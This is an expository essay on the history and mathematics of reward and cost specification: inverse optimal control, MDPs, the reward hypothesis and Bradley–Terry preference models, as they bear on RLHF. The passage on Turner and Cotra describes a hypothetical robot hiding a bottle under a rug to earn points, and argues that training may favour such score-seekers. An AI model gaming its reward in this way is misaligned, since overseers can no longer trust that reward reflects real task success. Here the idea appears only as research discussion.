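Nothing about the trolley determines whether $q/r$ should be 1 or 10. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe how designers chose weights once they had the Automatic Synthesis Program, software that turned a set of weights into a control rule. They tried different weights until the program produced a rule they judged good. Two engineers who worked this way, Reynolds and Rynaski, wrote in 1963 that the "real criterion of performance is judgment". They said they began with the quantities they wanted to keep small for physical reasons, then adjusted the weights by "cut-and-try".

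In 1965, Obermayer and Muckler concluded that the choice of a cost was arbitrary and subjective. They also doubted that one number could express the many aspects of performance that matter even in quite simple systems, and suggested that it might be pointless to work hard to find the best rule for so narrow a measure. Critics of RLHF now make much the same complaint about reward models, although the costs criticised in 1965 did not come from annotators.

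The practice continues in model predictive control, a later method in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead while respecting limits, such as the greatest force a motor can apply. Zanon and Bemporad (2020) write in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* that engineers often adjust its cost by trial and error until they find the performance satisfactory. Some newer tuning methods are partly automatic, and one kind uses preference-based optimisation, so stated preferences can now help determine the cost. Macroeconomists have used quadratic costs similarly. Bernhard and Deschamps mention a model of the Italian economy with a 20-dimensional control problem and three or four policy instruments, and observe that economists in this field care more about finding policies with satisfactory overall behaviour than about minimising a particular index.

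Some costs measure something outside the designer's judgement. If the trolley's owner wants to minimise an electricity bill that rises with the square of the effort, the tariff fixes $r$, and an engineer who changes $r$ to get a smoother ride is no longer minimising the bill. For many regulators, though, engineers adjust the weights until the system behaves as they want. Interconnects similarly describes costs as expressions that engineers select to elicit a behaviour. This makes costs harder to distinguish from preferences, because an engineer who compares two runs and keeps the weights that produced the better one is acting on a preference between behaviours.

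### From the rule back to the cost

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem of finding all the costs that a given control rule minimises. He restricted it to linear systems with one control variable and a state that the controller can measure, constant linear rules, and quadratic costs with constant weights. Without restrictions, every rule would be optimal for some cost. For example, if every action in every state costs zero, any rule is optimal, including one that makes the system unstable.

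For the trolley we can answer the question with the equations above. Since $k = p/(p+r)$, we have $p = rk/(1-k)$, and the Riccati equation then gives

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{k^2}{1-k}.$$

If we see the trolley halve its distance at every step, $k$ and $q/r$ are both 0.5. The weights $q$ and $r$ could be 1 and 2, or 10 and 20, because the rule determines only their ratio.

Now suppose $k = 1.5$. The trolley goes from 10 cm on one side of the mark to 5 cm on the other, then back to 2.5 cm on the first side, and so on. It settles, and at each step it is as far from the mark as it would be with $k = 0.5$. But the formula gives $q/r = -4.5$, which would mean rewarding either error or effort. The rule with $k = 1.5$ moves the trolley three times as far at each step as the rule with $k = 0.5$, so its squared effort is nine times as great. Since the errors are the same size, the rule with $k = 0.5$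 has a lower cost for any positive weights. An operator who cares only about the trolley's distance from the mark at each step would find both rules equally acceptable, even though the rule with $k = 1.5$ minimises no cost of this form.

For the continuous-time systems he studied, Kalman found that a stable rule is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if a quantity called the return difference is at least one in absolute value at all frequencies. This means the feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the system's components, which is what the older frequency methods had used feedback for. Some stable rules fail this condition, so they are not optimal for any such cost.

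The restriction disappears if we allow a richer cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control. Zanon and Bemporad proved for systems that move in steps, like the trolley, that every stabilising linear rule minimises a cost of this kind which is positive except when the state and the control are both zero. By their construction, one such cost for the rule with $k = 1.5$ is

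$$x^2 + 2(u + 2.5x)^2.$$

The second term is lowest when the motor moves the trolley back by two and a half times its error, which would leave it further from the mark than before. No physical purpose suggests this cost, and we can write it down only because we started from the rule and worked backwards. Defenders of expected utility face a similar problem when they redescribe outcomes to make the popular choices in Allais's gambles fit the theory, because almost any behaviour can be called optimal if enough descriptions are allowed.

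### Different costs, the same behaviour

A richer class of costs also makes it harder to recover the one that the designer used. Zanon and Bemporad show that infinitely many quadratic costs lead to the same rule. For the trolley, the cost $x^2 + u^2$ counts the error before each correction. We could instead count the error after it, with $(x+u)^2 + u^2$. The two totals for a run that settles differ only by the square of the starting distance, which no rule can affect, so both give $k = 0.618$. These costs are not rescaled versions of each other, and adding a constant does not turn one into the other. The behaviour therefore leaves more undetermined here than the zero and unit that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open. (Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gives conditions under which two costs lead to the same rule, for systems that need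 not be linear.)

Some of these differences matter when the motor changes. The cost $(u + 0.618x)^2$ also gives $k = 0.618$, because that rule keeps the cost at zero. If we fit a motor that moves the trolley twice as far for the same $u$, the best rule under $x^2 + u^2$ changes to $k = 0.414$. Under the other cost it remains 0.618, and the trolley now overshoots. We could not have learned which cost to use with the second motor by watching the trolley with the first.

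Zanon and Bemporad use this freedom to find a cost that reproduces a controller that already works well, so that a predictive controller can behave in the same way until it meets a limit. Among the many costs that fit, they choose one that keeps the computer's arithmetic accurate. They also describe a version that lets the engineer adjust how the controller departs from the original rule when it meets a limit.

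Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply Kalman's method to people. Psychologists and engineers had long suspected that a trained pilot or machine operator optimises something, though McRuer and Krendel admitted in 1957 that they would be "hard put" to specify what. In an earlier study, from 1960, Leonard varied the parameters of mathematical models of human operators to see whether other values would reduce the average squared error. Trained operators often came close to the minimum. The exception was aileron control in a simulated tail chase with an F-80 jet, where the subject concentrated on pitch and controlled the ailerons loosely. Under a cost that weighted both errors equally, this would count as poor flying, although it may have been a sensible way to divide attention. Obermayer and Muckler calculated weights from published models of human operators, but found that some of the models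 did not fit the theory and called their data inconclusive. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, a 2018 paper, takes up the same task for runs recorded with noise and describes its aim as to "reverse engineer" the cost. Reinforcement learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning.

### An optimum for the cost as written

Lambert and colleagues write that most reward or cost functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour, while models of human preferences cannot. The regulator supports the first half of this contrast, since the trolley's best rule follows from a short formula. But the formula depends on the linear system and the quadratic cost, not on where the weights came from. If a researcher asked passengers to compare rides in a lift and fitted $q$ and $r$ to their answers, the Riccati equation would give an explicit optimum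 for this model of human preferences too. Conversely, an engineer who writes a more irregular cost may have no formula for its minimum.

Neither the engineer nor the researcher can prove mathematically that the cost expresses what anyone wants. Zanon and Bemporad give an example where it clearly doesn't. The system is $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, so without control its error doubles at every step. The cost is $u^2$, which counts only effort. The optimal policy is therefore to do nothing, which has zero cost but lets the error grow without limit. If the engineer also requires the error to shrink to zero, the best rule becomes $u = -1.5x$, which halves the error at each step.

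Kalman's theory excludes this case with two conditions. The control must be able to bring the system to its target from any state, which ensures that an optimum exists, and every motion of the system must show up in the quantities in the cost, which ensures that the optimum is stable. An engineer can check both conditions from the matrices before she builds anything. Neither check would show that she had put the mark in the wrong place, or that the trolley's passengers would prefer it to stop less abruptly.

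## Markov decision processes and the reward hypothesis

We found the trolley's best rule by adding the cost of one step to the lowest possible cost from the next position onwards. Reinforcement learning uses the same recursion, but usually to maximise rewards when what happens next depends partly on chance. The field took the word "reward" from psychology and its mathematics largely from operations research, the study of how organisations should run things like stockrooms and production lines. Psychologists and operations researchers meant different things by "reward".

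### Returns and rewards before reinforcement learning

Lambert and colleagues trace the term to Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner, American psychologists who studied how animals learn. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when a cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats escaped faster with practice, and he concluded that an animal becomes more likely to repeat, in the same situation, whatever it did just before a satisfying result. He called this the law of effect. Skinner preferred the word "reinforcement" and defined it by its effect on behaviour. For example, food reinforces lever-pressing if a rat presses the lever more often after getting food for doing so. Neither account requires the animal to add up its rewards or aim at them.

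The operations researchers did add up returns and costs. By his own account, which Dreyfus reprints, the mathematician Richard Bellman began studying multistage decisions at the suggestion of Ed Paxson, whom he got to know around his 1949 summer at the RAND Corporation. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) calls the quantity to be maximised the "return". In one of its examples, a miner has two gold mines and one machine. Each time he uses the machine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the mine where he uses it or breaks beyond repair. He wants to extract as much gold as possible, on average, before it breaks. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) again states the general equation with a maximum, but replaces it with a minimum to find the inspection and repair policy with the lowest expected cost for a factory machine.

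The engineer Ronald Howard used the word "reward" in his book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960), whose second chapter is titled "Markov Processes with Rewards". In recollections from 1978, reprinted as Howard (2002), he traced the idea to a study he had worked on for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company of which customers should receive its catalogues. The model had about 50 states and one transition each season, and the reward for a transition was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. Sears regarded the work as confidential, so he used artificial examples in the book. He had not known of Bellman's ideas on improving policies when he was writing his thesis in 1957, though he thought his adviser might have.

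Work on costs, rewards and preferences did not appear in that order. Bellman was maximising returns six years before Kalman published his solution to the regulator, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had written about preferences a decade before Bellman's paper. Costs and rewards were not separate traditions either, since Bellman used both in one paper and Howard subtracted one from the other. The statistician David Blackwell, in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, called the reward "immediate income". Lambert and colleagues say these methods began solely as techniques of optimal control. That describes the mathematics fairly, but many of the early problems were commercial, and their costs and rewards were sums of money.

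### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the next one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, calls the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment, and treats rewards as coming from the environment.

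The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Each reward counts for less the later it comes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dollar ten seasons from now is worth about 35 cents today. Discounting keeps the total of an endless run finite. If no step gives a reward above 10, no return can exceed $10/(1-0.9) = 100$.

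A fixed discount factor $\gamma$ is also an assumption about what somebody prefers. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. No fixed $\gamma$ reproduces both choices, because $110\gamma^{101} > 100\gamma^{100}$ exactly when $110\gamma > 100$, so anyone who preferred the larger sum in advance would still prefer it on day 100.

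Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. If $V(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$, this gives the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In a toy version of the catalogue problem, an active customer brings in a profit of $10 a season, and a catalogue costs $2. If the shop sends her a catalogue, she is still active next season with probability 0.9. Without one, the probability is 0.5. A customer who lapses never returns and brings in no more profit. The reward for a season with an active customer is $8 with a catalogue and $10 without, so a manager who looked only at this season would not send one.

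Howard's method, policy iteration, starts from any policy and improves it. Suppose the shop never posts catalogues. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an active customer is worth $V = 10 + 0.9 \times 0.5V$, so $V = 18.2$. Posting one catalogue and then returning to the old policy would raise this to $8 + 0.81 \times 18.2 = 22.7$, so the new policy is to always post one. Under that policy, $V = 8 + 0.81V$, so $V = 42.1$. Skipping one catalogue would now give $10 + 0.45 \times 42.1 = 28.9$, which is worse, so the method stops. The new policy satisfies the Bellman equation and is therefore optimal.

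The best policy for Sears likewise did not have the highest immediate return. Howard recalls that it was expected to raise profit by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. The company tried the policy on a set of customers whose purchases it monitored closely, and the results confirmed the expected gain. Sears could check this because the reward was money, which it could count.

In a process with finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ below 1, an optimal policy exists, and policy iteration finds one if the probabilities and rewards are known. Which policy is optimal depends on $\gamma$ as well as on the rewards. In the toy problem, posting catalogues is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.4. A shop could calculate $\gamma$ from the interest rate it pays, whereas a researcher training a robot usually just chooses a value.

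### Objective, training signal and drive

For Sears, the reward was both what the company wanted and what the algorithm maximised. The two often differ. A chess programmer's objective is for her program to win, but she might reward it for capturing pieces, because captures are far more frequent than wins and so provide more training signal. The program may then learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

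In a passage of *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that Lambert and colleagues quote, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto compare the rewards of reinforcement learning to an animal's primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired because they mattered for reproductive success. Things that predict a primary reward can become rewarding themselves, and Singh and colleagues compare these to the value function, the $V$ of the Bellman equation. An inborn drive can also operate without serving the function it evolved for. Rats, for example, will work for water sweetened with saccharin, which gives them no energy.

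Lambert and colleagues use this comparison to support their claim that rewards are stable. It describes reward's place in the learning process better than where rewards come from in practice, since Howard's rewards came from a retailer's accounts.

In a 2022 post called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we should not expect an agent to pursue reward merely because it was trained with reward. In common algorithms, the reward affects how strongly an update changes the network. Suppose a cleaning robot puts a bottle in a bin and gets a reward of +1. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and those computations may be about bottles and bins. The robot would come to care about reward only if computations about reward had helped to produce the action. Turner pointed out that people can know a drug would be intensely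 rewarding and avoid it because of what they already care about. His view is close to Thorndike's, in that reward shapes behaviour without having to be its aim.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an opposing argument the same year. A robot that aims to clear away bottles and a robot that aims for a high score behave alike until the two goals require different actions, for example when a supervisor gives points for a bottle that the robot has hidden under a rug. In every such case the score-seeker earns more, so training favours it, provided that it has learned how people award points. Some agents also use reward directly in their decisions. DeepMind's MuZero, for instance, learns to predict rewards and plans its moves with those predictions.

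Turner's argument is a good reason not to infer an agent's goal from its reward function, but it does not establish that capable agents will ignore reward. Whether they do depends on what they know about their training and on how often reward diverges during training from the other things they might care about. The definition of a Markov decision process includes neither factor. The Bellman equation describes the behaviour that would earn the most reward, regardless of whether training produces that behaviour or what the network represents internally.

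### The reward hypothesis and the fifth axiom

Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. It implies that a reward can express the designer's objective. Bowling and colleagues combine the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

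"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each an observation and an action. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's. This comparison covers both goals with a deadline and goals that continue indefinitely.

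If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the hypothesis follows almost immediately. Every history then has a utility, and we can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility it brings. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A Markov decision process needs a reward that depends only on the latest transition.

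For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Take two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and a transition $t$ that could come before either of them. The axiom requires that putting $t$ first multiplies the strength of the preference for $A$ over $B$ by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on nothing except $t$. In terms of utilities,

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)],$$

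where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$.

An axiom about preferences can't start from utilities, so they state it with lotteries. Let $t$ be an hour in a queue, $A$ a concert and $B$ a book, and suppose a person prefers the concert to the book. One gamble gives an even chance of queue-then-concert or the book straight away. The other gives an even chance of queue-then-book or the concert straight away. The gambles differ only in which prize the queue delays. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, she must be indifferent between them. If $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, she prefers the queue to delay the book, because waiting halves the concert's advantage over the book. She becomes indifferent if each gamble instead gives the delayed prize with probability two thirds and the immediate prize with probability one third.

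The Markov reward theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each transition such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history $h$, where $u$ ranks lotteries by their average utility. The proof is short once von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has supplied $u$. We set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing happens, to 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ alone. Taking $A$ to be $h$ and $B$ to be the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes $u(t\cdot h) - r(t) = \gamma(t)u(h)$, which is the formula.

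This is the recursion in the Bellman equation, before any choice of action. A factor that is the same for every transition gives ordinary discounting, a factor of 1 gives a plain sum, and a factor of 0 means later rewards don't count, as at the end of a game. The theorem leaves only the unit of reward free. We can multiply every reward by a positive constant, but we can't add a constant to every reward, because the empty history fixes the zero point. This is why subtracting 2 from the reward at every step in CartPole was not a harmless change of scale.

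Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers $r$ and $\gamma$ from a preference relation that satisfies the axioms. It sorts the single transitions, together with each transition repeated twice. For each one, it then finds the probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is equally good. Annotators who only compare finished answers do not supply these break-even probabilities.

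### One coffee

Suppose a woman wants exactly one coffee in the morning. One cup has a utility of 1 for her, and none has a utility of 0. Two cups also have a utility of 0, because the second makes her hands shake. Her preferences satisfy the first four axioms, since she can rank any lottery over cups by its average utility.

Let $r$ be the reward for drinking a cup and $\gamma$ the discount that follows it. One cup requires $r = 1$. Two cups give $r + \gamma r = r(1+\gamma)$, which has to equal 0. Since $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, $1+\gamma$ can't be 0, so $r$ must be 0, which contradicts $r = 1$. The equations would work only with $\gamma = -1$, where the minus sign corresponds to a reversal in her preferences, because she prefers a coffee to nothing until she has drunk the first cup and then prefers nothing. The fifth axiom lets an earlier event weaken or remove a later preference, but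 not reverse it.

Adding a cup counter to the observation solves this. Drinking a cup when the counter is at 0 earns 1, drinking one when it is at 1 earns −1, and $\gamma$ is 1. No cups, one cup and two cups then total 0, 1 and 0. Bowling and colleagues allow for such repairs in a second version of their theorem, in which a designer who may observe more than the agent supplies the reward. The agent needs the counter too, or it will find that coffee sometimes earns 1 and sometimes −1 and have no way to tell when to stop. (Strictly, the fifth axiom covers every sequence of transitions, including impossible ones in which she drinks her first cup twice. Bowling and colleagues suggest a version limited to sequences that can occur, but don't prove it.)

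Adding facts to the state makes the reward hypothesis easier to defend but less useful, because each one multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about. If the state includes the entire history, a reward can represent any preference that satisfies the first four axioms. But no state then recurs within a run, so the agent can learn from experience only by working out which histories are alike.

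Extra memory does not repair everything. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose the two chances are equal and the designer values a policy at its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, so that policy is worth $1.5 - 0.75 = 0.75$. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so that policy is worth 1. The better policy has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and repair it by adding to the state.

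The repair can produce the right policy, but it can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking. She prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, so independence requires her to prefer an even chance of 1 or 0 to a certain 0 as well. But she values the even chance at $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, which is below the value of a certain 0. Adding a counter doesn't remove this violation of independence.

### Other routes to a reward

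Silviu Pitis had connected the four axioms to reinforcement learning in 2019. He added three more and derived a discount factor that depends on the state and action, arguing that a fixed one can't capture every preference we might consider rational. His factor can exceed 1 for a while, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reached a similar result with one additional axiom, memorylessness, which requires that a person's preference between two futures not depend on the past. If she prefers a walk to a film, she must prefer it whatever she had for lunch. The coffee drinker's preferences violate this axiom. Preferences that also satisfy it can be represented with two numbers for each transition, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows, instead of a separate number for every possible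 history. A stronger axiom sets every multiplier to 1, which gives the plain sum of rewards. An even stronger one reduces that sum to the final state's score minus the starting state's score, which suits an agent that cares only where it ends up.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can take any value from zero upwards. (Their proof assumes a positive factor, and the result needs one. With a factor of zero, a person who preferred the walk to the film would become indifferent after lunch, which memorylessness forbids.)

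In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues fixed an environment and defined a goal as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. They found goals of each kind that no Markov reward can express. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If a reward made both of these policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state. By the Bellman equation, taking the same action in both states would then also be optimal, even though those policies are unacceptable.

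In another counterexample, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a goal, because both policies produce the same histories. They trace the courier's case to their fifth axiom. The remedy is the same as in the coffee example, since a courier who remembers the first turn can get a reward for making the opposite one. So the impossibility results of Abel and colleagues are compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, because the former treat a goal as a way of behaving and the latter treats it as a preference among histories.

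Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. One of them, the reward machine, is a general form of the cup counter. It changes the reward function as it moves between a finite number of internal states. They found that reward machines can express some tasks that temporal logic formulas can't, and vice versa. They argue that none of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Someone who abandons Markov rewards because they can't express her goal may therefore end up with an objective that no available algorithm optimises well.

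### Is reward enough?

David Silver, Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximization of reward". A squirrel that maximises its food has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels. Maximising one simple reward can therefore require many abilities if the environment is rich enough. They also pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that received reward only for the results of its games and learned openings and tactics that nobody had programmed.

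This claim does not depend on Sutton's earlier one. An agent might become intelligent by maximising a reward that expresses nobody's goals, as squirrels became clever without anyone intending it. The Markov reward theorem does not support the claim either, because a reward can represent a goal perfectly and still be hard to learn from. The thermostat that gets +1 only near 70°F has this problem when the room is at 50°F. Silver and colleagues did not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. A critic would see this as the main gap, because a process that takes as long as evolution would be enough only in principle.

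Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They objected mainly to representing reward as a single number, arguing that animals have several drives and that some combinations of objectives cannot be reduced to one number. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar worry about an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They report that rewards with several dimensions can express more than a single number can, but only by violating at least one of the axioms. Someone who accepts all five axioms as standards for a rational goal therefore has no need for the extra dimensions, but someone who thinks that no saving of energy could compensate for a risk to passengers has a reason to reject the continuity axiom.

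Another of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments holds even if every axiom is true. If the price of electricity doubles, a taxi company that kept separate estimates of safety, punctuality and energy use can change the weight on energy use and recalculate. A company that learned only their weighted sum has to learn again, because the sum adequately described what it wanted at the old price but didn't preserve the separate estimates.

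### Whole answers as single actions

Ordinary RLHF avoids most of the difficulties that arise over time. The prompt is the state, and the complete answer is a single action that ends the episode. Because there is only one step, no earlier event can reverse a preference between answers, and the fifth axiom imposes no condition. A reader who wants exactly one joke in an answer has the same preferences as the coffee drinker, but a reward model that reads the whole answer can give 1 for one joke and 0 for none or two. Treating each word as a separate action doesn't bring the problem back, because the state then includes all the text so far, including any earlier joke.

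The problem of missing memory can return in a long conversation. If developers score every reply on its own and add up the scores, a reward model that favours clarifying questions will reward asking the same one five times in a row. Giving the reward model the conversation so far lets it take earlier replies into account. The developers would still need to know how much each reply adds to the value of the whole conversation, and an annotator's choice between two replies does not measure that.

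The first four axioms apply even to a single answer, and scoring that answer as one action does not make annotators' preferences more likely to satisfy them. Bowling and colleagues defend their axioms against the evidence of human irrationality by arguing that a person can have a consistent goal and still act inconsistently. This defence is reasonable for a designer who can write down her goal, but it helps less in RLHF, where the annotators' behaviour is the main evidence about the goal.

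The usual training objective also violates the independence axiom, for a reason unrelated to annotators. Suppose that two answers have the same score and that the starting model gives each half the time. A policy that keeps this mixture incurs no KL penalty, while a policy that always gives the same one of the two answers incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln 2$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The objective therefore ranks the mixture above either answer alone. Under independence, anyone who is indifferent between two answers must also be indifferent between either answer and a coin toss between them. Developers have practical reasons for including the penalty, but the objective is then no longer an expected utility, even if the reward model's scores are perfect utilities for some annotator.

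## The Bradley–Terry model: from choices to scores

Two annotators who compare the same answers often choose differently, and the same annotator may choose differently a week later. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not allow for this variation, since it assumes that a person either finds A at least as good as B or does not. The Bradley–Terry model uses the variation to decide how far apart to place the scores of A and B. The more reliably people choose A over B, the larger the gap, and most reward models get the spacing between their scores in this way. The method began with a psychologist's attempt to measure handwriting.

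### Thurstone's handwriting scale

Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a child's drawing. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927), he supposed that an observer perceives a slightly different degree of excellence each time she looks at the same specimen. She judges A better than B whenever she perceives more excellence in A at that moment. These fluctuations reverse her judgement more often when the two specimens are closer in quality, so the proportion of judgements in A's favour indicates how far apart they are.

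Thurstone spaced his scale so that the degrees of excellence perceived in any one specimen follow a normal curve. In the simplest case, the curves all have the same width and the fluctuations are independent, and the distance between two specimens is

$$S_A - S_B = \sqrt{2}\;x_{AB},$$

where $x_{AB}$ is the point on a standard normal curve below which the observed proportion lies. If the observer prefers A three times in four, $x_{AB}$ is 0.67 and the distance is 0.95. The unit is the width of the fluctuations, and the zero is whichever specimen the researcher chooses.

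Thurstone's score was a perceived magnitude, although he made no claim about what it corresponded to in the brain and called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The score did not have to match anything physical either. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he pointed out that his proportions were of similar judgements, not correct ones, because a judgement of excellence has no objective standard of correctness. He could therefore extend the method to values, and *The Measurement of Value* describes its use to scale the seriousness of offences. A perceived magnitude is different from a utility, since someone can see that one signature is finer than another without caring which is on the letter.

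The law first applied to a single observer who judges each pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal". To extend it to a group whose members judge each pair once, Thurstone had to assume that their perceptions also follow a normal curve. He thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

### From odds to scores

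Two years later the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way to rate chess players from a tournament in which not everyone had played everyone else. He gave each player a positive number for playing strength, and a player's chance of winning a game was his strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. In a taste test, a recipe's rating summarises how it fares against the others, without any theory of how tasters sense flavour.

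R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice. McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the axiom requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when other options become available.

Suppose people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at the same odds. If we offer all three at once, the axiom preserves both sets of odds, so the chances of choosing A, B and C are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. The odds of A against C are then 9 to 1, and they stay the same when we offer only A and C. People must therefore choose A over C 90 per cent of the time, even if we have never asked anyone to compare the two.

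In general, we can give each option a strength $v$ in proportion to its chance of being chosen from the whole set. The chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where the score $r$ is the natural logarithm of $v$. Taking logarithms turns multiplication of odds into addition of gaps. The gap between A and B is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, and so is the gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is 2.20, which is $\ln 9$ and gives 90 per cent again. Thurstone's equation predicts 91 per cent from the same data, so the choice between his curve and Luce's axiom hardly matters here.

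Adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. With a reward model, annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer could even add 100 to the score of every poem and leave the recipes alone without changing any prediction. The scale of the scores is fixed, however. Doubling them would widen the gap between A and B to 2.20, and the model would predict that people choose A 90 per cent of the time, when they actually chose it 75 per cent of the time.

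Statisticians fit the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford University textbook, show that the Elo rating system used in chess does this one game at a time. After each game, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 0.1, a favourite with a predicted 90 per cent chance of winning gains 0.01 after a win and drops 0.09 after a loss. A reward model also learns more from surprising choices, but each choice changes the parameters of a network that scores every answer.

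Large gaps are much harder to measure than small ones:

| Share choosing A over B | Score gap | Standard error with 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 |

If A wins all hundred comparisons, no finite gap between the scores fits best, because a larger gap always makes that result slightly more probable. Developers stop the scores from growing without limit by penalising large values or by ending training early. For the most lopsided comparisons, these choices can affect the size of the gap as much as the annotators' choices do.

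### Utility with noise

Daniel McFadden, an American economist, wanted to predict how people travel. He recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. As the train fare rises, each commuter switches to the car at some fare. Because tastes differ, commuters switch at different fares, so the share taking the train falls gradually. McFadden set out his method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972). It helped to predict the use of public transport, according to the Nobel Prize website.

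McFadden wrote the utility of an option as an average part plus a random part, $U = V + \varepsilon$, and assumed that people choose the option with the highest total. Suppose the random parts are independent and the chance that one of them is below $y$ is $\exp(-e^{-y})$. If A's average exceeds B's by $d$, a person chooses A when B's random part is less than A's plus $d$. Averaging over A's random part gives

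$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-y}\,e^{-e^{-y}}\,e^{-e^{-(y+d)}}\,dy = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. McFadden showed that, with independent and identically distributed random parts, Luce's general formula requires this particular distribution. The number that Zermelo had read as playing strength was now the average utility of an option, measured against the amount of noise.

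The noise can come from variation within a person or between people. In Thurstone's model, the same observer's judgements vary, but McFadden noted that the mathematics is the same if each person has fixed tastes and the researcher draws people at random from a varied population. Economists prefer this second reading because it treats everyone as rational. A 75 per cent preference for A may therefore mean that each annotator chooses A three times in four, or that three quarters of them always choose A. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn the same scores in either case.

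### The red bus and the blue bus

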